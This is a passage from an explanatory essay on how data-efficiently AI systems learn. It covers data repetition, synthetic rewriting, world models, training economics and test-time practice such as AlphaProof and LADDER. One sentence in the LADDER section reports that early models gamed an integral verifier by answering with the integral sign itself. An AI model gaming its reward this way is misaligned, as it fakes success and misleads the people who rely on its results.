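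The limit of 7 or 8 also applies only to a developer that starts from the best balance of parameters and data. Many developers train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the best balance, the corrected formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 160. This may matter for driving because Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. That is around 3,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses, so a model that fits in the car may need to train on many more miles of driving than a larger model would.

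#### Training huge models on little data

The formula also assumes that developers keep training models in the usual way. Gwern proposes a different way that might let very large models learn much more from very little data.

The idea builds on grokking, which researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. Such a network first memorises its training problems and fails on new ones, but if training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to solve those too. In Gwern's explanation, the network first reaches a memorised solution close to its starting weights. Pressure to keep the weights small makes this solution unstable, and the network eventually moves to a simpler, general method. He suspects that today's language models are stuck with memorised solutions, while people forget most details but learn the general method.

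He suggests training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of very varied text. The size of the weight updates would rise and fall in cycles. Large updates would push the model out of a memorised solution, and small ones would let it settle into a better one. The model would look like a failure for most of the run, which may be why nobody has tried this. To test the idea with less compute, researchers could check whether a smaller model trained this way improves faster on the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems than one trained normally.

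Gwern calls the proposal speculative. Grokking is well documented only on small problems, and the five failed runs show that increasing model size doesn't help without the right training. Still, his proposal shows how model size could matter far more than the Chinchilla law implies.

### Thin feedback

Reinforcement learning that gives one score for a whole attempt provides far less information than pretraining, which gives feedback on every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

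Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, so that is the most a model could learn from a single token in pretraining. A model that already knows which tokens are common can learn only about 11 bits per token, and a well-trained model that can often guess the next token can learn about 3. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score gives at most 1 bit per attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than the 3 bits from pretraining. On tasks that take an agent a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

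The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the score is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

Ord measures information per token of computation, which differs from sample efficiency because attempts scored by a program use no external data. His argument still affects sample efficiency in two ways. First, some feedback has to come from the world, and a system that learns one bit from each month-long project will learn slowly however much computing power it has. Second, as Patel points out, RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model almost always fails at a skill, a developer first has to collect demonstrations from human experts, which are external data.

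A small amount of feedback can still improve a model a lot if it concerns the skill being trained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million rollouts, each scored right or wrong. At one bit per score, that is at most 5.3 million bits of feedback, or around 660 kilobytes. Pretraining gets that much information from about 1.8 million tokens of text, at 3 bits per token. Yet training on this feedback raised the model's AIME 2024 score fivefold. Every bit was about whether the model had solved a maths problem, whereas much of the information in web text is about details like the exact wording of a comment. The model also already knew a lot of maths, so the feedback may have needed only to strengthen methods it sometimes used.

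Ord accepts that some bits of information are worth more than others. He suggests that RL can make a model very good at a narrow task but improves its general ability less. He also considers giving partial credit, but doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from each score. People often get much richer feedback, because a teacher can explain which step went wrong and why. People may therefore need less data partly because their feedback is more informative, rather than because they learn better from the same information.

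### A missing learning algorithm

Byrnes thinks that the brain uses a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million similar units, whose connections start out random.
2. The genome is small, so the design of this system must be fairly simple.
3. The system can learn vision, language, science and how to run a company, and no known algorithm can do this from similar experience.
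4. So there is a fairly simple algorithm, unlike those in today's AI systems, that learns much better than they do.

He illustrates the difference with a restaurant. Someone who expects today's methods to succeed might plan to collect thousands of emails and files from restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in, whereas people learn to run restaurants without either.

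Byrnes also thinks this algorithm would need very little computation. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics chip (GPU) could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses store at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming GPU.

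The opposing view is that the known differences between people and AI systems are enough to explain the gap. These include prior knowledge, brain size, innate rewards, replay of past experience and planning with a world model, which is a learned simulator of the effects of actions. Researchers have already built versions of each into AI systems, though usually in narrow settings. Most of them save data by using more computation. If this view is right, closing the gap would take larger computers, and Byrnes's estimate for the GPU would be at least a thousand times too low.

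Byrnes replies that some of these techniques don't make the comparison fairer. A person replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to the world, so human replay takes time away from new experience, while a computer can replay the same data millions of times. He would therefore still count those repetitions when asking whether a machine learns as well as a brain. He grants that the brain might just be a very large network, but thinks the evidence from neuroscience is against this, since the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a Transformer.

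Some evidence from AI research itself can support either side. Several network designs now perform about as well as the Transformer, but none clearly beats it. This could mean that the design matters little and nearly all the gains come from more data and computation, or that all these designs share a weakness that a different approach would avoid.

Byrnes makes a good case that better learning is possible, because the brain does it. His case that it would take little computation is much weaker, because it depends on his controversial estimate of how much the brain stores and on the missing algorithm saving both data and computation.

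It is also hard to say how soon anyone would find such an algorithm. Byrnes points out that simple, valuable ideas can go unnoticed for many years, as wheels on suitcases did. He expects language models to be no more than a helpful tool in the search. But according to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency.

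### Cheap text

Cheap text has also given developers less reason to economise on data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the best of them, differences in training computation explained 80% to 90% of differences in performance, so a company that wanted to lead did best by training a larger model on more text.

Wasteful training can also be a sensible investment. Patel observes that nobody would train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer. But a company needs to train a model only once and can then use it in billions of sessions.

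If low incentives were the main cause, serious attempts to save data should produce quick gains. Such attempts have had some success. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) limits training data to 100 million tokens but does not limit computation. Within weeks, an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are combined) with 18 billion parameters in total matched the performance of a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. Later methods in the same setting have raised the saving to about 13-fold. This is more than larger models alone could achieve under the Chinchilla law, so changes to the training method clearly matter.

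A 13-fold saving is still small compared with a 100,000-fold gap, and it may shrink at larger scales. Cheap text also can't explain why AI systems need so much data in areas where data is expensive. AI companies pay billions of dollars a year for expert examples, and they would save a lot of money if their models could learn from fewer.

### Whether training has become more sample-efficient

Training has become more sample-efficient in recent years, but most estimates of the improvement are modest. One of the clearest records comes from a competition to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the computation required fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or 30 in total. The model's size stayed roughly constant, so most of the saving probably came from using fewer tokens. Some of the methods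 used in the competition may not work on larger models.

Byrnes's estimate is lower. He thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He relies partly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which tested many of the best-known improvements and found that most had small effects. A 100,000-fold gap would take about 24 years to close at 1.6-fold improvement a year, and about 44 years at 1.3-fold. These projections assume a constant rate of progress, which a new learning method or faster AI research could change.

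Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues this from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it plausible. Developers can now match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at about 1/600th of the original cost. Byrnes roughly estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient software for 2.5 and better data for 8. Better data reduces the number of tokens a model needs, but it doesn't make the model a better learner.

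Some newer results are larger but measure savings in computation, not data. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less computation. That saving could come from using fewer tokens, fewer parameters or both, so it doesn't show how much the need for data fell.

There is much less public evidence about RL. AI companies have strong reasons to make it more sample-efficient, because they are spending heavily on it and it has produced large gains. They have probably made progress, but they publish few figures that would show how much.

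## How extra computation can replace scarce data

Training algorithms have become more sample-efficient by perhaps 30% to 60% a year, which is too slow to help a developer that is short of data now. Such a developer often has spare computing power, however. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer can use the extra computation to get more out of each real example by training on it again, rewriting it, or building a simulator from it.

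Kim and colleagues measure how much data a method saves by comparing it with ordinary training. If the method reaches some loss with D tokens, and ordinary training would need D′ tokens to reach the same loss, the saving is D′/D. For example, if the method needs 200 million tokens and ordinary training would need a billion, the saving is a factor of 5.

### Training on the same text again

Most early large language models were trained for one epoch, meaning a single full pass through the dataset, because new text was plentiful. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much worse repeated data is than new data. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and an identical model on one pass through 178 billion different tokens. The loss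 was only 0.5% higher with the repeated text.

They also fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values.

| Passes | Worth, as a multiple of the original text | Value compared with the same amount of new text |
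|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 16 | Falls towards zero |

The formula's predictions for the lower rows are too optimistic because it cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some runs but left out most of those runs when fitting the formula.

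Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each further pass does more harm than the last, and that the harm is worse for large models and small datasets. The simplest version of their correction adds a penalty to the loss that the Chinchilla law predicts:

penalty = P × R × (parameters ÷ different tokens)

where P is a constant. To test a fuller version, they took 500 million tokens and trained the model that each formula predicted would do best. The table gives the perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

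| Formula used to choose the model | 10^19 operations | 2 × 10^19 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 18.95 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 18.65 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 18.48 | 17.73 |

With either of the older formulas, doubling the computation produced a worse model. The Chinchilla law led to a model with 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data, which overfitted. The corrected formula led to one with 2.2 billion parameters and only three passes. So extra computation can replace data only if the developer divides it well between model size and number of passes.

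Developers can also reduce overfitting directly with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%.

#### How far repetition can go

Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually made the model worse. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual level, performance kept improving as models got larger. Combining models into ensembles improved performance further, perhaps because each model picks up different features of the same text. Three models with 300 million parameters each together did better than the researchers estimated a single model of unlimited size would.

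Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an ensemble of unlimited models, each of unlimited size, would reduce the data needed by a factor of 5.17. The best ensemble they trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and reduced it by a factor of 3.75. Q Labs later achieved a 10-fold reduction with a larger ensemble trained on half as much text. Kim and colleagues expect their reduction to persist with larger datasets, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of a leading model's training set.

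Making up for scarce data takes far more computation. Training five such models for 16 passes each, as the published settings suggest, would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A single pass over 200 million tokens, with a model of the size the Chinchilla law favours for that much data, would take about 1/11,000 as much. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly found that reaching the best loss on 100 million tokens took around 7,000 times more computation than the usual single pass.

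Most of that extra computation is needed to train the model rather than to run it. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained one small model on this text mixed with the real data. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth as much computation to run.

The researchers report their largest data saving, 17.5 times, on maths. They combined eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens of maths text, and the combination averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single copy trained on 73 billion tokens, in one pass, scored 39.2%. However, the single copy used settings from an earlier project. On the 4-billion-token dataset, changing one of those settings (the number of examples per update) raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better tuning would probably have raised the single copy's score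 too, so 17.5 is likely too high.

Newer methods add smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hide random parts of the text while the model predicts what comes next, which helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. Time is also a limit, because getting the most from a small dataset can take a prohibitive number of updates, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). Each update has to wait for the one before, so buying more chips does not remove the delay.

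### Rewriting the text

A model that reads a page again sees the same words, but a rewritten page can show it the same subject from another side. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, devised a method in which almost everything comes from the original dataset:

1. They search the dataset for pairs of related documents, such as the paper that introduced the Transformer and a program that implements it.
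2. They take a model that has already trained on the dataset and train it further to write one document of each pair when it receives the other. They call the result a synthesizer.
3. They give the synthesizer documents drawn at random from the dataset, and it writes a new, related document for each.
4. They train a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 billion real tokens. Every version of the model trained on 200 billion tokens in total.

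| What the model trained on | Average on six question-answering tests |
|---|---|
| The 10 billion real tokens, 20 times over | 47.7% |
| The 10 billion real tokens, 12.5 times over, and 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2% |

Synthetic text recovered 42% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have brought. In a run five times larger, it recovered just under half, but this result is less reliable. Yang and colleagues did not have enough real text for a full comparison, so the model given more real text had only about 10 times as much. The differences were also small, and synthetic text did better than real text on two of the six tests, which suggests noise.

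Each version in the comparison gets the same amount of final training, but the comparison leaves out the computation used to make the synthetic text. The synthesizer starts as a model already trained on the dataset, so the whole procedure could take around twice as much computation as simple repetition.

A model can learn from text that contains no new information about the world. One explanation is that ordinary training treats every document separately and misses what related documents have in common. To write a good companion to a document, the synthesizer has to work out what the document is about. Yang and colleagues add that their method helps only because Transformers are poor at making such connections unaided. For example, a model that has read "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A unless its training text also includes the reverse. Rewriting therefore spells out some of the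 connections that a better learner would make by itself.

Kim and colleagues found a simpler example of the same effect. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it write text, and trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model did better than the first one, although it had no new information. Training only on another model's output can make a model worse, but mixing in the original data prevented this.

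Rewriting also introduces errors. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a real forum post about San Diego coffeehouses complained that Café Lestat bought good beans but made poor espresso. A synthetic version praised the café as the best in the city. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Such errors may matter little for a model learning general English, but they would matter a lot in medicine.

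Other studies agree that synthetic text helps but differ on how much of it to use. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that its rewritten text gave 5.2 times as many effective tokens as simple repetition. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found the best results when synthetic text made up 60% to 80% of the total, and concludes that models still need real web text for common sense and variety of language. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes another study, in which the best share of rephrased text was near 30% and rephrased text alone was worse than natural text. The right share probably depends on the kind of rewriting.

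Some reported data savings come partly from not counting all the data used. If an outside model does the rewriting, as in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), it brings in knowledge from its own training data, which should also count as external data. Yang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem, although they use a small outside model to find related documents.

Using synthetic data can sometimes save computation as well as data. Lee and colleagues' training on 160 million synthetic tokens of grid patterns worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

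### Practising in a simulator

When an AI system learns by acting, experience is usually scarce, because a robot can break things and a game runs at a limited speed. A system with a world model can use a small amount of real experience to learn how its surroundings work, and then practise inside the model.

#### EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, tested on 26 Atari games, learns each game from 100,000 moves, or just under two hours of play. It works roughly as follows:

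1. The agent plays and stores what it saw, what it did and how many points it got.
2. A network learns to turn each screen into a compact description, and to predict the next description and the points that would follow from an action.
3. Before each real move, the agent picks up to eight possible actions and runs 16 short simulations to see which leads to the best result.
4. In each training step, the agent goes back to 256 stored moments, searches again from each with its newest model, and learns to play more like the result of the search.

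The usual score for these games is scaled linearly so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The mean greatly overstates its performance because three games (*Breakout*, *Demon Attack* and *Asterix*) supply more than half of the total. It beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games.

It did very badly in some games, scoring 0 in *Freeway*, where people average 29.6, and about 100 in *Private Eye*, where people average nearly 70,000. Points in *Private Eye* are rare, and earning them takes a long sequence of actions that a person can often guess from what the objects look like. A simulator learned from two hours of play cannot reproduce rewards that the agent has never come close to finding.

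The simulator is also least reliable when the agent has the least data. For the first 40,000 training steps, EfficientZero V2 does not use simulated estimates of a position's value and learns mainly from points scored in real play.

#### Whether imagined experience counts

EfficientZero V2 does one training step per real move, and each training step runs 16 simulations from each of 256 stored moments, so it takes at least 4,000 imagined steps for every real one. Over the whole training run, these add up to about ten months of continuous play at the game's normal speed. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel says that the original EfficientZero simulated dozens of games for each real step, and he concludes that whether it was more sample-efficient than people depends on the measure used. Version 2's simulations are short look-aheads, not whole games, but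 his conclusion still applies.

When Byrnes compares a machine with a brain, he counts the machine's replayed data, and he would count imagined experience too. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go system, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and could have played the rest inside its own learned model. Byrnes says he would find this interesting but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how the system learns.

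A comparison between a machine and a person should count all the play the machine goes through, as with AlphaStar's self-play. EfficientZero V2 needs ten months of play to match what a person learns much faster, so it is not evidence that anyone has found a brain-like learning algorithm. But Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful when computation is plentiful and data is strictly limited.

#### Dreamer

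The Dreamer agents apply the same idea to *Minecraft*, where finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3 (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) was the first to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It did so within 100 million steps in the real game, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

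In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without letting it play the real game. It first learned to predict the video that would follow each action. Then it learned to imitate the players and recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions.

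The researchers then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long attempts. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. An earlier agent from OpenAI, which learned by imitation from about 100 times as many hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks.

Dreamer 4 did not need less experience than DreamerV3, since 2,541 hours is about 106 days, but it did not have to act in the real game while learning. This could be valuable for robots, because a half-trained robot may be dangerous. Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings of players' actions, which are more expensive to collect than video alone. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours included actions, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as when all of them did, reaching 85% of the fully trained model's score on one measure and 100% on another. Ordinary video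 without a record of the controls could therefore supply most of the data such a system needs.

Dreamer 4's simulator runs in real time on one graphics processor, and people who played inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks. But its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. These limits are serious for a task that takes 20 minutes, and even more so for running a business.

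Developers of language models have had less reason to train a simulator, because much of what their models practise on is software. Running a real program usually takes less computation than predicting what it would do, and is more accurate. Practice tasks are often what is scarce in these domains, and a model can write them.

### One training run can serve every copy

A company can more easily justify extra computation when it can spread the cost over every copy of the trained model. Researchers sometimes call this "learn once, deploy many".

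Suppose an insurer wants to assess hail damage to cars from photographs. It spends $20,000 on 200 examples from experts and $1,980,000 on computation to generate practice from them, and the finished system costs $1 per claim to run. A human assessor costs $11 per claim in pay. Training each assessor costs $10,000, and the average assessor handles 5,000 claims before leaving, which adds $2. If F is the cost of training the system, a its running cost per claim, and h the full human cost per claim, the system breaks even after

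F ÷ (h − a) = 2,000,000 ÷ (13 − 1) ≈ 167,000 claims

which is about as many as 33 assessors would handle.

| Claims | Cost of training per claim | Full cost of the AI system per claim | Cost of a person per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,001 | $13 |
| 167,000 | $12 | $13 | $13 |
| 10 million | $0.20 | $1.20 | $13 |

If training needed ten times as much computation, the system would break even after about 1.7 million claims. That would rule it out for a small insurer but hardly matter to one with 10 million claims. A system can therefore learn very inefficiently by human standards and still be much cheaper to use.

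*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) derives a formula that gives the same answer as the Chinchilla law when data is free. As data gets more expensive, the best choice shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes through them.

This reasoning works only for skills that many copies of a system can share. Every insurer could use a system that can read a photograph of a dented bonnet. But few firms would spend $2 million to teach a system which of their own repair shops tends to overcharge, since that knowledge is useful only to the firm itself. Patel thinks much of what people learn at work is similarly specific to one firm, so a single shared training run would not cover it.

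### What human-level sample efficiency would mean

If developers can make up for poor sample efficiency with computation, they may never need to match people before AI systems become very capable. Ryan Greenblatt has made an argument to this effect, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations over a lifetime of learning.
2. The largest AI training runs will soon use about 10^27 operations, or some 3,300 lifetimes' worth.
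3. If an AI system could learn from each experience as well as the best people do, with no more computation than a brain uses, existing computers would therefore be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once.
4. Meanwhile, AI systems can become very good at many tasks without such efficiency, through generated practice, heavy use of computation and training that serves every copy.
5. So AI systems will probably automate AI research before they match the best people at learning on the job.

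The figure for the brain is very uncertain because nobody knows how many computer operations it takes to reproduce what a synapse does. Spread over 18 years of waking life, 3 × 10^23 operations is about 8 × 10^14 a second, or 8 a second for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. We can instead treat the brain as a Transformer with one parameter per synapse and use Patel's upper estimate of 100 billion tokens of sensory experience. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 10^25 operations, which would reduce the 3,300 lifetimes to 17. Byrnes would put the figure for the brain lower, since he thinks one gaming GPU could train a human-level system.

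The estimate for training runs seems about right. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^27 operations if the model used every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so training one of this size could take several times fewer operations.

It is less obvious that 3,300 lifetimes of learning would make a system vastly superhuman. There is enough text, since 3,300 lifetimes at 200 million words each come to 660 billion words, a small part of what leading models already train on. But people also learn from the results of their actions, and a faster learner would still have to wait just as long to see whether a new drug or business succeeds.

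Even so, the developer could run many copies. By Greenblatt's estimate of the brain's computation, a computer that does 10^27 operations in 100 days could run about 150,000 human-level learners at once. If they could pool what they learned, they would soon know far more than any person, even if each learned only as well as an ordinary person. This may take longer where learning depends on slow experiments, but the basic conclusion seems right for fields such as mathematics and software.

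The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the system would use no more computation than a brain. Most methods that save data do so by using more computation, often thousands of times more. If matching people took 3,300 times as much computation as a brain uses, a run of 10^27 operations would cover only one lifetime of learning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed fewer moves than people in unfamiliar games but cost over 20 times as much per game. Greenblatt allows for this, saying that either AI systems will remain less sample-efficient than people or matching people will take more computation per experience. The brain, though, is evidence that a learner can use both data and computation efficiently.

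The lifetime figures alone also don't establish the conclusion about timing. They suggest that AI systems using as much computation as a brain would not stay at a human level of sample efficiency for long before becoming superhuman. If so, the automation of AI research would have to come before that point or very soon after it. Greenblatt's argument that it would come before relies on his claim that AI systems can master research through heavy practice. That is plausible for writing code and running short experiments, since a program can check much of that work and every copy of a system can use what is learned in one training run. It is less certain for choosing what to study, where good feedback is rare. And if Byrnes is right that there is a simple, powerful learning algorithm still to be found, a person could find it before AI research is automated, in which case human-level sample efficiency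 would come first.

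## Practising on tasks like the target

Greenblatt's argument assumes that AI systems can master a task through heavy practice, even if they learn little from each attempt. The most direct evidence comes from test-time training, in which a system receives a target problem and updates its weights before giving a final answer. One problem contains very little data, so the system needs a way to get more. It can write variants of the target, choose similar tasks from an existing collection, or attempt the target thousands of times.

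### Writing variants of the target

#### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next step of a proof, and a search program explores the most promising sequences of steps. The network trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and maths, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs, and then by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems. A language model produced these problems by translating about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean, often in several ways.

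When search alone fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train for that problem:

1. A Gemini language model sees examples from a set of 791 pairs, each made up of a problem and a useful variant of it. It then writes variants of the target. Some are simpler or more general than the target, and others are intermediate results that a proof might need.
2. A program adds more variants by systematically changing the target's assumptions or conclusion.
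3. Lean rejects any variant that is not a well-formed statement. The most promising ones, such as those whose text is close to the target's, become starting points for the next round. After up to 15 rounds, there are hundreds of thousands of different variants for each target.
4. A copy of the network tries to prove or disprove the target and its variants. Lean checks the attempts, and the network trains on the successful ones. A scheduler favours problems that the network has solved in some recent attempts but not all.
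5. Work on the target and its variants stops once the network has proved the target.

The variants Gemini writes can be true or false, because the network can also learn from disproving a false statement, and Lean checks a disproof as reliably as a proof. A new target therefore needs no external data beyond its own statement, since the same 791 pairs are used for every target.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They measured computation in TPU-days (one of Google's AI chips running for a day). The last column shows the extra computation per problem for each percentage point gained over the row above.

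| Method | Computation per problem | Problems solved | TPU-days per added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 0.05 |
| Variant training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 4.9 |
| Variant training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 102 |

Each point in the last row took about 21 times as much compute as each point in the row before. Across all 258 problems, the largest budget is 129,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that the network's main RL training took. The compute per point rose more slowly on a set of university-level Putnam competition problems, from about 8 TPU-days to 42.

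These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the training itself, because search was given at most 12 TPU-hours, far less than variant training used. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained about 1.2 points each time the computation doubled. At that rate, search alone would have reached 52% at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500, each about 2 points below variant training. Search may well have levelled off before then, but the table is still weaker evidence for variant training than it appears.

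At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after training for two to three days on variants of each one. One of the three was the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof ruled out 98% to 99% of the wrong ones on two problems but only 7% on the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

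General-purpose models have since overtaken AlphaProof. At the 2025 Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Days of practice for one problem therefore achieved a result about a year before general models could do so without such practice. A year's lead could matter a great deal for a dangerous skill, but developers may not need to continue this kind of practice as their models improve.

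#### Simplifying a problem until the model can solve it

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) taught small models to solve integrals. Solving an integral means finding a function whose rate of change is a given expression. The model writes easier variants of a hard integral, then easier variants of those, until it reaches some it can already solve. It then practises on all of them by RL. *LADDER* gives this example of one path from a problem to an easy variant (answers added).

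| Level | Integral | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ∫ (x² + 1) / (x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx | arctan x |
| 1 | ∫ x² / (x⁴ + 1) dx | A long sum of logarithms and arctangents |
| 2 | ∫ 1 / (x² + 1) dx | arctan x |
| 3 | ∫ 1 / x² dx | −1/x |

The example also shows how badly a model can judge difficulty. The denominator of the original is (x² + 1)², so the expression simplifies to the level 2 variant. The level 1 variant is much harder than the original. In one experiment, about 8% of variants were effectively unsolvable and many more were harder than their originals. These variants wasted computation but did little harm to the training, because GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt scores zero.

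Getting enough variety was also hard. When Simonds and Yoshiyama asked the model for easier versions, it repeated itself. They got better results by suggesting three to five specific changes, such as lowering an exponent, and asking for ten variants at a time.

The verifier tests a proposed answer F at five random points between −10 and 10. It checks that the change in F over an interval of length 0.1 around each point matches a numerical estimate of the integral to within 1%. For example, the integral of 1/(x² + 1) over the interval around x = 2 is about 0.020. Arctan x also changes by about 0.020 there, so it passes, while ln(x² + 1) changes by about 0.080 and fails. Early models hacked this reward by answering with the integral sign itself, so Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to catch such answers.

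After a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on about 500 variants of each of ten integrals, its score on 100 other integrals rose from 1% to 82%. When it trained on only the ten originals, its score never rose above 3% and soon fell to zero, because it had almost no successes to learn from. The starting score was low partly because Simonds and Yoshiyama chose integrals that this model could not solve but a larger one could. But both training runs started from the same model, so the variants clearly account for the difference in results.

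That experiment taught a general skill, but Simonds and Yoshiyama also trained a model for individual questions from the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50% at first and 73% after practising on 9,000 variants of questions from earlier years. For each question it still got wrong, it then wrote about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 steps, which raised its score to 90%.

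The exam has only 20 questions, so the last gain is three or four questions. A question also counted as solved if the model got it right at any point in the 100 steps. A real user could also pick out a correct answer from any step, since a program can check an integral, but OpenAI's o1 model scored 80% without such a checker.

Practising for single questions worked only after the broader training. Without that training, the original model solved none of those extra questions after 100 steps of practice on their variants. AlphaProof, too, had trained on millions of problems before it practised for any single problem. Similarly, the model in the first section that learned from a single maths problem already had most of the skill it needed.

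#### Variants without known answers

Lean and numerical integration can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. Most questions have no such checker, so Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, let the model's most common answer stand in for the correct one. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The model answers a question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the label.
2. If between 12.5% and 87.5% of the attempts agree with the label, the model rewrites the question in several ways that should leave the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the method makes no variants of that question.
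3. The model trains on each version separately, with a new vote for each.
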